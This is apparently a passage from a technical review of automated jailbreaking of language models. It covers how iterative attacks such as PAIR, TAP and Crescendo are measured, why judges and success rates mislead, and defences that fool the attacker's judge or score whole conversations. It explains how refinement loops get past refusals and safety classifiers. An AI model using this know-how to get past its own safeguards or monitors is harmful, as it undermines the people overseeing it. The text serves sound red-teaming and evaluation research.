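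The effect was weaker with a newer model, GPT-5.5. On a selected set of tasks, having the target write the attacks lowered the score by 2.4 to 10.6 points, depending on the framework and attack type. In three of the four settings, having the target do both jobs worked slightly better than having separate sessions do both. The best arrangement was the same as before in all four. Kang and colleagues leave the number of tasks and the attack budget to their supplementary material and don't report how much the results vary between runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

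### How a reluctant attacker distorts a robustness score

Kang and colleagues warn that a low attack success rate may partly reflect how the proposer behaved, and so overstate the target's robustness. GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw withstood 43.3% of direct misuse tasks when it wrote the attacks itself, but only 13.8% of the same tasks when a separate session wrote them.

Safety training could make this worse. If a developer trains a model to refuse to write attacks and then uses the model to test itself, its robustness score will rise even if it is no harder to attack. An apparent improvement from one version to the next could come entirely from weaker tests.

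Attacker models can also underperform or refuse when the target is a different model. When Chao and colleagues tried different attacker models in PAIR, GPT-3.5 succeeded on 69% of the requests against Vicuna, while the open model Mixtral succeeded on 88%. They suspected that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and its trouble keeping to the required format. Xiong and colleagues found that their attacker model refused to work on 16 of HarmBench's 400 requests until they added an extra step. The instructions that human red teams receive can change results too.

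Testers can reduce the distortion by using the same attacker model for every target they compare and reporting how often the attacker refused. If the attacker refused, no test took place, so the refusal shouldn't count as an attack that the target withstood. Weak attempts are harder to spot than refusals. One check is to give the same diagnosis to a second attacker model and see whether it does better.

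### Automation compared with skilled people

Automation is much faster and cheaper than working by hand. PAIR took an average of 34 seconds and less than three cents to find a jailbreak for Vicuna, whereas Scale AI's human testers needed 13 to 17 minutes for each success. The testers faced better-defended models, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but people are unlikely to match the volume of automated testing. Purpura and colleagues note that the expense of human testing limits the number and variety of test cases. Automation also spares people from reading large amounts of disturbing material.

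A tool can also apply the same procedure to every new version of a model, whereas human testers may tire or change their approach as they gain experience. The tool's results still vary. PAIR, for example, scored 88% and 93% with the same set-up. But a developer can measure that variation by running the tool several times, and can rarely afford to do the same with experts.

New ideas are the weak point. Most of the tools depend on human techniques somewhere, and they usually get worse without them:

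- PAIR's success rate with Vicuna dropped from 93% to 76% when Chao and colleagues removed the sample attacks from the attacker model's instructions.
- AutoDAN-Turbo improved from 88.5% to 93.4% with GPT-4 Turbo after Liu and colleagues added seven strategies from other researchers' papers.
- Over ten generations against Llama 2 7B, AgenticRed used attack templates and evolutionary operations in all ten and a known method of discouraging refusals in eight.

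Yuan and colleagues attribute AgenticRed's repetition to what its language model learned from existing red-teaming research. They made the prompts more varied by rewarding successful attacks that differed in meaning from earlier ones. But prompts can differ a lot in meaning and still rely on the same trick, so this doesn't show that the system found a new kind of attack.

Human testers don't automatically produce varied attacks either. Purpura and colleagues report that crowdsourced attacks tend to follow a few templates, but that human panels have been particularly good at multi-turn attacks. That advantage probably comes from experienced testers. The results of Scale AI's testers also suggest this, with the caveats given earlier.

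The obvious split is for people to look for new techniques and for tools to test how well each one works. CoP suits this split because a tester can add a principle in a sentence or two without retraining anything. People can also choose the relevant attacks after a model generates them, as in AART, a tool described by Purpura and colleagues.

### Safety training and regression tests

A list of successful jailbreaks is useful to a developer mainly as material for refusal training. Mehrotra and colleagues note that experts wrote such prompts by hand for GPT-4's safety training, and suggest that tools like TAP could take over some of this work. Chao and colleagues propose using PAIR to generate data for training both safer models and better attacker models.

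MART and APRT, two research systems that Purpura and colleagues describe, make this a continuing process in which the attacker model improves its attacks while the target learns to resist them. The developer can use the strengthened target in a product. A fixed set of training prompts goes out of date as the model changes, but an attacker that keeps learning can look for the weaknesses that remain.

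The quality of the training data matters as much as the amount. If a judge wrongly labels a harmless reply as a jailbreak, training on that example may teach the model to refuse something it should answer. AgenticRed's judge made this mistake often enough that a developer would want people to check at least a sample of its labels. If the attacks are repetitive, the model may learn to recognise the techniques one tool uses most and remain vulnerable to others. Combining attacks from several tools with human attacks would help.

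Developers can also keep successful jailbreaks as regression tests, which check that a fault hasn't come back. They store each prompt with the original request and the model's settings, then rerun it whenever they change the model, its instructions or its filters. Each prompt needs several runs because replies vary. It also helps to keep some prompts out of training, because otherwise the test may show only that the model has learned to refuse those exact prompts.

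Conversations are harder to reuse as tests. A developer can resend the user's messages from a successful Crescendo attack, but the new version of the model may reply differently and change the course of the conversation. Running the attacker model again avoids this problem, but the test then differs every time.

Even for single prompts, a collection of old jailbreaks can make a model look safer than it is. Mehrotra and colleagues took 42 prompts that TAP had found for GPT-4 Turbo and tried them on Claude 3 Opus, where only 6 worked. When they ran TAP on Claude 3 Opus directly, it succeeded on 60% of the requests. The two models come from different companies, so the gap may well be smaller between versions of the same model. Still, developers who only rerun old jailbreaks will learn whether known faults have returned but very little about new ones. To find those, they need to run fresh attacks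 on each version.

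## Measuring whether a bypass is reliable

A jailbreak's reported success rate depends on what the tester counted, how many tries the attack had, and who or what judged the replies. It also depends on whether the tester chose the prompt because it had already done well. Any of these can change the rate by tens of percentage points, even with the same prompt and model.

### Four rates with one name

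Researchers use the term attack success rate for at least four different quantities:

- Success per attempt is the share of individual replies that meet the attack's goal.
- Success within a budget is the share of requests for which at least one of a fixed number of attempts succeeds.
- The share of requests ever broken counts every request that any attempt broke, whatever the wording, settings or version of the attack.
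- Success on new requests is the rate on requests that the attacker didn't use while refining the prompt.

Suppose someone refines a template on 20 requests until it works half the time, but it then works only 2% of the time on 80 new requests.

| Quantity | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Success per attempt, all 100 requests | 11.6% |
| Success within 20 attempts, all 100 requests | 46.6% |
| Share of requests broken after 200 attempts at each | 98.6% |
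| Success per attempt on the 80 new requests | 2% |

All four figures describe the same template, but only the last shows that it isn't a reliable bypass.

The share of requests broken at least once also grows when a tester tries several versions of an attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports this for PAIR and another family of attacks. In both, the most successful version failed on requests that versions with other settings broke, so a developer who fixed only what the best version exposed would leave the model vulnerable to those requests. This share is therefore useful to developers, but a tester who wants to know whether a particular prompt is reliable needs its success rate per attempt.

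### Success over repeated tries

A prompt that succeeds 10% of the time (p = 0.1) has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries (k = 20), by the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A paper that counts any success in 20 tries can therefore report a success rate of about 88% for this prompt.

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that no try affects another. Sending an unchanged prompt in fresh conversations comes close to meeting these assumptions. Retrying within one conversation doesn't, because earlier refusals stay in the context, and neither does refinement, because it is meant to raise p from one try to the next.

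The formula also goes wrong if someone puts in an average over different requests. Suppose a prompt works 20% of the time on half of the requests and never works on the rest. The average is 10%, so the formula gives 88% for 20 tries. The true figure is about 49%, because 20 tries are enough to succeed on nearly all of the first half but the prompt never works on the other half. Whenever requests differ in difficulty, using the average overstates the rate of success within a fixed number of tries. Testers have to measure that rate directly or calculate it separately for each request.

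### How much a few tries can show

A success rate from a handful of tries is only a rough estimate. One way to show the uncertainty is a 95% Wilson interval, a range from a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For s successes in n tries, with p̂ = s/n and z = 1.96, its two limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

A simpler formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works well for large samples but badly for small ones. After ten successes in ten tries, it gives a range from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

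| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 74% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 35 of 35 | 100% | 90% to 100% |

Ten tries with three successes are too few to show whether a prompt works rarely or more often than not. Even after 27 successes in 30 tries, the prompt could fail a quarter of the time. A tester needs at least 35 tries without a failure to put the lower confidence limit on the success rate above 90%.

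These intervals cover only the randomness in repeated replies to one prompt. They don't measure how the prompt would do on other requests, however many replies are sampled. Ten replies to each of 30 requests are much weaker evidence about requests in general than one reply to each of 300. The StrongREJECT benchmark has 313 requests, enough to estimate a jailbreak's average score to within about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 90% confidence.

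### Why the chosen prompt needs a fresh test

People who refine a prompt usually report the version that did best, so the winner's curse described earlier can inflate their success rates. Suppose 20 wordings each have a true success rate of 10%, and a tester tries each one 10 times. Each wording has about a 7% chance of succeeding three or more times, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%.

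Suppose a tester tries 20 wordings ten times each, and every wording has a true success rate of 10%. The tester will probably pick one that worked at least three times, although it is no better than the other 19. The Wilson interval does not correct for this selection, because it assumes that the tester chose the prompt before seeing the results. For three successes in ten, the interval excludes the true rate of 10%.

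The remedy is to retest the chosen prompt in fresh conversations and report only the new results. In 30 new tries, a prompt that works 10% of the time will succeed three times on average, and it has only a 0.2% chance of repeating a 30% success rate by succeeding at least nine times. Including the original ten tries would inflate the final rate. If the prompt succeeded in 3 of those ten and then in 3 of the 30 new tries, the pooled rate would be 15% instead of the correct 10%.

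Retesting several finalists and reporting only the best can reintroduce selection bias. Reusing requests can also bias the result. If a tester tries a prompt on 50 requests, rewrites it based on the failures and tests it on the same 50, there are no new requests left to measure it on. The safest approach is to set some requests aside at the start and use them once, after the last rewrite.

### When a judge mistakes a reply for a success

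These calculations are useful only if the judge can tell a success from a failure. A common mistake is to count a reply as a success when it sounds cooperative but contains nothing useful. For example, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce the result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

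To find out how common this problem was, the researchers used 17 jailbreak methods on 60 forbidden requests and collected 1,361 replies from four models. Five paid labellers scored each reply, and the researchers treated the median score as correct. They compared it with scores from nine automated judges, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column below shows how closely each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks used on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the labellers' ranking, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order.

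| Judge | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Judge instructions from PAIR | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT's scoring instructions | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Searching for refusal phrases exaggerated success and also tended to rank the jailbreaks incorrectly. Souly and colleagues explain this by showing that the jailbreaks that reduce refusals most also tend to make answers worse. They tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests anyway, so any drop in its scores came from lower-quality answers. They also applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that had drawn the fewest refusals from other models generally produced worse answers. The later tests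 on Claude models found much smaller losses in the most capable ones, so counting refusals may mislead less with those models than it did in 2024.

Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out, leaving an average error near zero. On replies that people gave at least some credit, StrongREJECT's scores were off by about 0.20 on average. A refinement loop relies on these replies because it compares partial answers that differ only slightly in quality.

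StrongREJECT's measured accuracy also applies only to the model that Souly and colleagues tested it with. Nguyen and colleagues gave its instructions to a different model, Qwen3 30B, and warn that the original accuracy checks don't carry over. They compared Qwen3's judgments with those of a trained classifier on the same attacks. For DeepInception, which wraps requests in a science-fiction story, the success rate was 0% according to the classifier and 37.3% according to Qwen3. For the translation attack, the classifier's figure was 62.7% and Qwen3's was 2.7%. Neither judge was consistently stricter, and without human labels nobody can tell which made more mistakes.

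Style alone can change a judge's verdict. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, as a bulleted list, a news report or a story. Human labels for the rewritten replies matched the original labels almost perfectly, so the changes had hardly affected how harmful the replies were. Three of the four judges nevertheless missed more harmful replies in story form:

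| Judge | Harmful replies missed, original | Harmful replies missed, as a story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged more harmless stories instead. Bulleted lists slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges. The sample was small, and the largest increase was only 12 replies. Still, HarmBench's classifier had almost no average error in Souly and colleagues' test, so a judge that is accurate overall can be badly wrong about one kind of reply. A jailbreak that asks for fiction could look less effective than it is.

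More precise instructions for the judge may not fix this. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that language-model judges mostly apply their own boundary between safe and unsafe, even when their instructions specify a different one. A tester who writes a careful definition of success still has to check that the judge applies it.

### How refinement multiplies a judge's errors

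A judge with a low error rate can still produce many false successes over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues consider a judge that wrongly accepts each failed reply with an independent probability of 1%. If an attack that never works is tried 50 times on each request, the judge would wrongly accept at least one reply for about 39.5% of requests (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

Many refinement loops stop as soon as the judge accepts a reply, so they collect failures that the judge mistakes for successes. Suppose 2% of replies are real successes, and the judge accepts 90% of those and 5% of failures. Out of 1,000 replies, it accepts 18 real successes and 49 failures, so only 27% of the reported jailbreaks are real. This share falls as the target's safeguards improve. With the same judge, it would be about 3.5% if real successes were ten times rarer.

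The problem gets worse when the attacker model can see the scores, because it can then learn to exploit scoring errors, as Nasr and colleagues' attacker model did against StruQ. Gong and colleagues' defence uses the same weakness against attackers.

Using a separate judge for the final results removes only some of the inflation, because judges based on similar models may share the same errors. People therefore still need to read a sample of the accepted replies, as well as some rejected ones to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

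### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing success rates is meaningful only if the rates describe quantities that are sensible to compare and the tests measure those quantities accurately. Nobody would judge a new medical treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the standard treatment's three-year rate, but jailbreak studies often make comparisons of this kind.

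One of their examples is a 2023 paper by Huang, Gupta and colleagues, which reported that its method succeeded on 89% of requests with Llama 2 13B, while GCG, which searches for effective strings of tokens, succeeded on 31%. Huang's team sampled 392 replies to each request under various settings and counted the request as broken if the best reply succeeded, but GCG got only one reply per request. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the figures don't show which method is more effective.

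Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna 7B, a small open model, reversed when they changed how many replies each attack could use. When DeepInception got one reply per request and a rewriting attack got up to 25, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of the requests and the rewriting attack on 64%. When each got up to five, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The number of replies may not explain the whole change, because the rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one. The researchers didn't repeat the full experiment, so they can't say how much the results vary from run to run.

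The plain request, which serves as the baseline, needs to be tried as many times as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the difference between 83% and 88% means little.

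But many of those 160 requests were not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten about political activities and found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline requests and two harmless ones. If the other categories have similar problems, both the 83% and the 88% success rates partly reflect answers to acceptable questions, which are not evidence of weak safeguards.

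Judges can distort a comparison even when they are equally accurate on both sides. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts. On average, the judge then reports a rate of

tα + f(1 − α)

Suppose two models each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. If the judge marks 76% of the first model's harmful replies and 16% of its safe replies as harmful, the reported rate is 46%. If those figures are 90% and 30% for the second model, the reported rate is 60%, so the second model appears much more vulnerable than the first. Andriushchenko and colleagues had this problem with Claude 2.1, which had an unusual way of replying safely that their judges often marked as harmful.

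A tester who has measured t and f against human labels can correct the reported rate using α = (reported rate − f)/(t − f), which gives 50% for both models in the example. This correction works for success per attempt. To correct success within a budget, the tester must first work out how the errors build up over repeated attempts.

### Cisco's test of single prompts and conversations

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which Cisco published in May, shows how difficult these conditions are to meet. It compares 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 separate prompts. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies, and Cisco counted 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations across all the models.

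Multi-turn success rates ranged from 8% to 88%. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |

Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose by 55 percentage points, while the rates for Amazon's three Nova models fell by 26 to 35 points. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models, although a third of the single prompts had worked on it. In Cisco's earlier study of eight open models, by contrast, multi-turn rates were two to ten times higher than single-turn rates, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*.

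Conley and Chang don't explain why the Nova models did better in conversation, but the difference in material between the two tests may be the reason. The single prompts used techniques such as impersonation and paraphrase, and succeeded most often with hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The conversations covered categories such as murder and attempts to extract hidden prompts. A model that is particularly vulnerable to some of the single-turn techniques could score badly on that test and well on the other. The gap between a model's two rates therefore doesn't measure the effect of conversation alone, and the extra chances an attacker gets within a conversation also affect it.

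Comparisons between models on the same test are more reliable. The clearest is between the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, where turning on reasoning cut the multi-turn rate by about 45 points. That setting made more difference than switching between most of the models, and a report that gave only the model's name would have omitted it.

Small differences need more caution. Conversations averaged about 4.8 attacks each, but the published margins of error are calculated as if the attacks were independent. If attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the true margins are wider. Conley and Chang also warn against drawing conclusions about how one model handles one category, since many of those figures come from only five attacks.

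They also reused success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them, and they give no error rates for whatever mix of people and software produced the labels. They chose many of the prompts because these had worked well before, so the success rates don't predict how often ordinary misuse would succeed. They tested the underlying models without the filters and instructions that a finished product might add.

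Cisco sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need outside testing and protection. It did publish the Nova results, which support that message less than the others do. Other researchers would still need the prompts, replies and labels to check the rates.

### How instructions to the attacker change the result

The instructions given to the attacker can affect the success rate even if the target, judge and search method stay the same. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and identified 13 ways the set-ups and instructions differed. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined the harm in detail, while others just asked the red team to make the AI behave badly.

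The researchers then took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers and had a language model adapt each one to three areas of harm: physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy. They described the harm in each area at three levels of detail, from broad to very specific, which produced 45 sets of instructions. The same attacker model wrote 100 prompts from each set and refined them with PAIR against five open models, making 22,500 attacks. After the researchers removed failed replies, a single judge scored the remaining 20,812 results.

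| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly | 18.3% |
| Harm named more narrowly | 16.1% |
| Harm named very specifically | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without a definition of the harm | 18.7% |
| With a definition of the harm | 15.1% |

For physical harm and harm to autonomy, attack success fell steadily as the instructions named the harm more specifically, but for psychological harm it was highest with the most specific instructions. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a precise target helps the attacker focus its attempts, but can also lead it to a subject where the target model has strong safeguards. They found the same main patterns with a more capable commercial model as the attacker, and again with that model as the target.

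The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the number of attacks suggests. Whether the instructions contained either depended entirely on which of the five originals they came from, and those originals also differed in other ways. The results for length rest on 45 texts, and the statistical model accounts for each text's source and subject but not for other differences between texts, so it probably makes the effect look more certain than it is. The study also can't show how human testers would respond to the same instructions, since no people took part.

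Feffer and colleagues report that changing the area of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target did (1.31). But the five targets came from only two families, Mistral and GLM. The target would probably matter much more in a more varied group, since multi-turn success rates in Cisco's test ranged from 8% to 88% across targets.

They conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions behind it. That seems too strong, because most differences in the table are a few percentage points, much less than a change of judge or budget can cause. But a few points can hide a small improvement between two versions of a model, or create the appearance of one, so developers who compare versions should keep the instructions fixed.

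### What a usable report must state

A tester can document a bypass without publishing the jailbreak itself. Nguyen and colleagues, Chouldechova and colleagues, and Feffer and colleagues recommend much of the information below. The number of prompts tried matters because of the selection effect. A usable report states:

- what counts as a success, including any score threshold, and whether the rate is a share of attempts or of requests
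- how the tester chose the requests, why the model should refuse them, and which ones the attacker used during refinement
- the exact version of the model and its settings, including temperature, reasoning mode, system instructions and filters
- the query budget, the number of separate searches and the rule for stopping, along with calls to other models and any hours of expert work
- the judge's version and instructions, its error rates on replies from this target and this attack, and whether it also guided the refinement
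- the attacker's instructions, or a description of their length, examples and definitions if the full text would be too dangerous to publish
- the success rate of the plain request with the same settings and number of tries
- how many prompts the tester tried before choosing this one, and the number of successes and tries in the fresh test, with an interval

The tester should also keep every prompt and reply, including the failures, so that others can rescore them with a better judge. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

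A tester reporting on a single prompt might say that the best of 20 wordings succeeded in 27 of 30 fresh conversations on its original request (confidence interval 74% to 97%), while the same request in plain wording succeeded in 1 of 30. On 60 new requests, with one try each, the best wording succeeded 12 times (12% to 32%). The tester would add that two people read every reply. The bypass in this example is repeatable but doesn't carry over well to other requests.

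## Defences that act on the refinement loop

To refine a prompt, an attacker needs replies that show whether it is improving, a conversation to build on, access to the harmful answers, and enough attempts. Defences can interfere with any of these. The evidence is strongest for filters that check the answer, because people spent thousands of hours trying to get past them. Defences that mislead the attacker's judge have worked well against automated attacks, but their developers haven't tested them on human attackers.

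### Misleading the attacker's judge

D-Judge rewords the target model's replies before they reach the user, making them sound more harmful without changing the information in them. The loop's judge J and updater U therefore receive the reworded reply instead of the original.

Each reply goes through three steps:

1. The target writes its reply as usual.
2. A small language model rewrites the reply so that a judge is likely to give it a higher score for harmfulness.
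3. Another model checks whether the original implies the rewrite and the rewrite implies the original. If either test fails, the rewriter tries again, up to five times.

If a harmless reply gets the top score, an automated attack stops and wrongly reports success. If the score is high but not the maximum, the attack wrongly treats the reply as progress and builds its next message on it.

In a copyright example from Gong and colleagues, the original reply mentions that some people download protected material illegally and describes the legal penalties. Llama Guard, the safety classifier that PAIR used as its judge, rated this reply 47% likely to be unsafe, and a second judge scored it 3 out of 5. When the rewriter turned the same facts into instructions, the figures rose to 99.97% and 4. A more hedged version scored 20% and 2.

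The check on meaning matters because some readers would say that an instruction and a description don't mean the same thing. The researchers had people compare 100 rewrites with the originals and judge whether both gave the same amount of usable information. People agreed with the automatic check on 90% of the rewrites it accepted. The check also rejected 28% of the rewrites that people considered equivalent, which requires extra attempts but does no other harm.

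To train the rewriter, Gong and colleagues took about 18,000 moderately harmful replies from a public collection and had a language model write five harsher-sounding and five milder-sounding versions of each. Llama Guard estimated the probability p that each version was unsafe, and a harsher version counted as successful if its p was higher than the original reply's. The rewriter first learned from 64,902 pairs to turn a milder version into a harsher one with the same meaning. It was then trained with direct preference optimisation on 44,635 pairs to favour the version with the higher p. Judges use different scales, but they agree more often about which of two replies sounds worse, so training on comparisons should carry over to judges the defender has never seen.

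It carried over imperfectly. Across 14 judge set-ups, 45% to 70% of the rewrites passed the check on meaning and raised the judge's verdict. The main experiment used 159 HarmBench requests and GPT-4o as the target. The table compares D-Judge with Qwen3Guard, the most effective ordinary filter the researchers tried.

| Attack | No defence | Qwen3Guard | D-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 81.8% | 54.7% | 12.0% |
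| Chain of Attack | 75.5% | 54.1% | 6.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 37.1% | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 24.1% | 15.1% | 5.0% |
| X-Teaming | 73.0% | 58.0% | 17.0% |
| Average | 58.3% | 40.4% | 8.6% |

The researchers counted successes by applying the usual check to the target's original reply at the point where each attack stopped, rather than using the attacker's scores, which D-Judge distorts.

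D-Judge's effect depended heavily on the attacker's choice of judge. In a separate X-Teaming test, it cut the success rate from 51.6% to 6.4% when the judge was GPT-4o, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% when it was the newer GPT-5.4. The defence may therefore weaken as judges improve. It was also less effective against PAIR and TAP, which search for a single prompt. PAIR's success rate fell from 64.0% to 30.0%, and TAP's from 80.2% to 36.0%.

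D-Judge makes responses modestly worse for ordinary users. On a benchmark of instructions with checkable requirements, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations out of ten, the average fell from 8.99 to 8.34 and the writing score from 9.65 to 8.25. Some of that drop may not reflect worse responses, since D-Judge is designed to change how language models grade text. The rewriter also tends to remove hedges and warnings, which someone with a medical question may need, and neither benchmark measures that loss.

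Rewriting also delays replies. The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and averages 1.5 attempts per reply in ordinary conversations, so a 500-token reply would take about four seconds longer. The user would probably see nothing in the meantime, because the check compares complete texts.

### Decoys after a refusal

*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a related defence, ProAct, which acts only when the target refuses. One model detects the refusal and summarises the topic in a few words. A second model uses the summary to write a decoy that looks like a successful jailbreak but contains nothing harmful. A third model acts as the attacker's judge and sends the decoy back for improvement until it classes the decoy as a successful jailbreak or the attempts run out.

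The argument for decoys is that they may end an attack the first time the target refuses, whereas an ordinary filter has to catch every dangerous message in a long attack. Zhao and colleagues also argue that plain refusals help attackers improve. Among PAIR attacks that eventually got past an input filter, they found that 12% had succeeded by the first step, 36% by the third, 80% by the fourth and all by the fifth. But the cumulative share would rise with repeated attempts even if the attacker learned nothing, and the sample leaves out the attacks that failed.

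Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct with four attacks, six target models and four benchmarks. In half of the 96 combinations, it brought the attack success rate below 5%. With GPT-4.1 mini and HarmBench, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 77% to 13%. With the small Qwen2.5 7B and another benchmark, it fell only from 97% to 78%. The weaker results are probably because ProAct does nothing when the target answers without refusing, unless a separate filter triggers it. With an output filter as an extra trigger, X-Teaming succeeded on at most 2% of the requests in each benchmark, compared with 8% to 26% with the filter alone.

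ProAct did worse in an independent test. Gong and colleagues found that it reduced the average success rate of their five attacks on GPT-4o from 58.3% to 42.4%, and Crescendo's success rate only from 81.8% to 72.9%. They were comparing ProAct with their own defence, so they had an interest in the result, but they used ProAct's original settings.

ProAct left scores on the instruction benchmark unchanged, which is unsurprising because models rarely refuse harmless instructions. A greater risk is that the target wrongly refuses a legitimate question and ProAct then gives the user convincing nonsense instead of an honest refusal. Decoys could also fool a red team hired by the provider, so testers need access to the target's original replies.

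### Human readers and attackers who know of the defence

Both defences exploit mistakes by automated judges that a person may not make. D-Judge deliberately leaves the information in a reply intact, so someone reading for content can still tell whether the answer is useful. Many of ProAct's decoys are strings of symbols or encoded text that supposedly contain instructions. Someone in a hurry might believe the attack had worked until they tried to use the result. Zhao and colleagues tested the decoys only on language models, and GPT-5 gave 100 of them an average of 4.52 out of 5 for compliance.

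Gong and colleagues tested some attackers who knew about D-Judge. Warning the judge that replies might have been reworded made no difference, and X-Teaming still succeeded 17.0% of the time. When the attack continued after receiving the top score, its success rate rose to 30.8%, so early stopping explains only part of D-Judge's effect. The researchers also trained a version of D-Judge that makes replies sound less harmful, in case future judges learn to discount exaggerated language. With this version, X-Teaming succeeded 34.8% of the time and needed more rewrites.

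These are small changes to an existing attack, and an attack designed around the defence might do much better. Zhao and colleagues report no comparable test. On one benchmark, between 29% and 95% of ProAct's successful defences, depending on the attack and target, occurred because the attacker's judge accepted a decoy, so ProAct probably also depends on the attack stopping early.

D-Judge also has little effect on a jailbreak that someone has already perfected on another model, because the prompt doesn't need feedback from the defended system. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this limit. However, jailbreaks often transfer poorly between models, as TAP's prompts did between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

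### Reading the whole conversation

A multi-turn attack can consist of messages that look harmless individually, so one defence is to judge the conversation as a whole. Some detectors keep a running estimate of risk, but this isn't enough if they can't detect the signs of an attack. In Gong and colleagues' comparison, two of these detectors reduced average attack success from 58.3% to only 50.2% and 54.2%, while Qwen3Guard, which they classed as a single-turn filter, reduced it to 40.4%.

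Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, examined this problem with GradSafe, a detector that was designed for single prompts and needs access to the model's internal computations. GradSafe pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates the gradient, which shows how changing each of the model's parameters would affect the probability of that reply. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients in certain parameters. The detector's score for an input x is

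S(x) = cos(g(x), g₀)

where g(x) is the gradient for that input and g₀ is the average gradient for a set of known harmful prompts. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

To adapt GradSafe to conversations, the researchers scored the user's messages in overlapping groups of a fixed size and used the highest group score as the conversation's score. They left out the model's replies because they wanted to stop an attack before the model wrote anything harmful. The attacks were the 537 conversations from Scale AI's testers and 149 successful conversations from automated Crescendo. For comparison, they used 183 harmless conversations written by a language model and 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs.

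The table shows how well the scores separated attacks from harmless conversations for Llama 3.1 8B. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Messages scored together | Human attacks, synthetic comparison | Human attacks, real comparison | Crescendo, real comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
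| One | Not reported | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Three | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| All | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.32 |

The detector looked nearly perfect on synthetic conversations but did worse on real ones. The alarm threshold was an even bigger problem, because it flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations and 90.9% of the real ones. Some of the real conversations contained jailbreak templates or similar text, which the researchers kept because a deployed detector would have to process such text too. This may make the detector look somewhat worse than it is, but it could hardly explain a false alarm rate above 90%.

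Even the best version would be hard to use. It caught 51% of the human attacks when scoring one message at a time, with a threshold that flagged 10% of real conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, a million conversations would produce about 500 correct alarms and 100,000 false ones.

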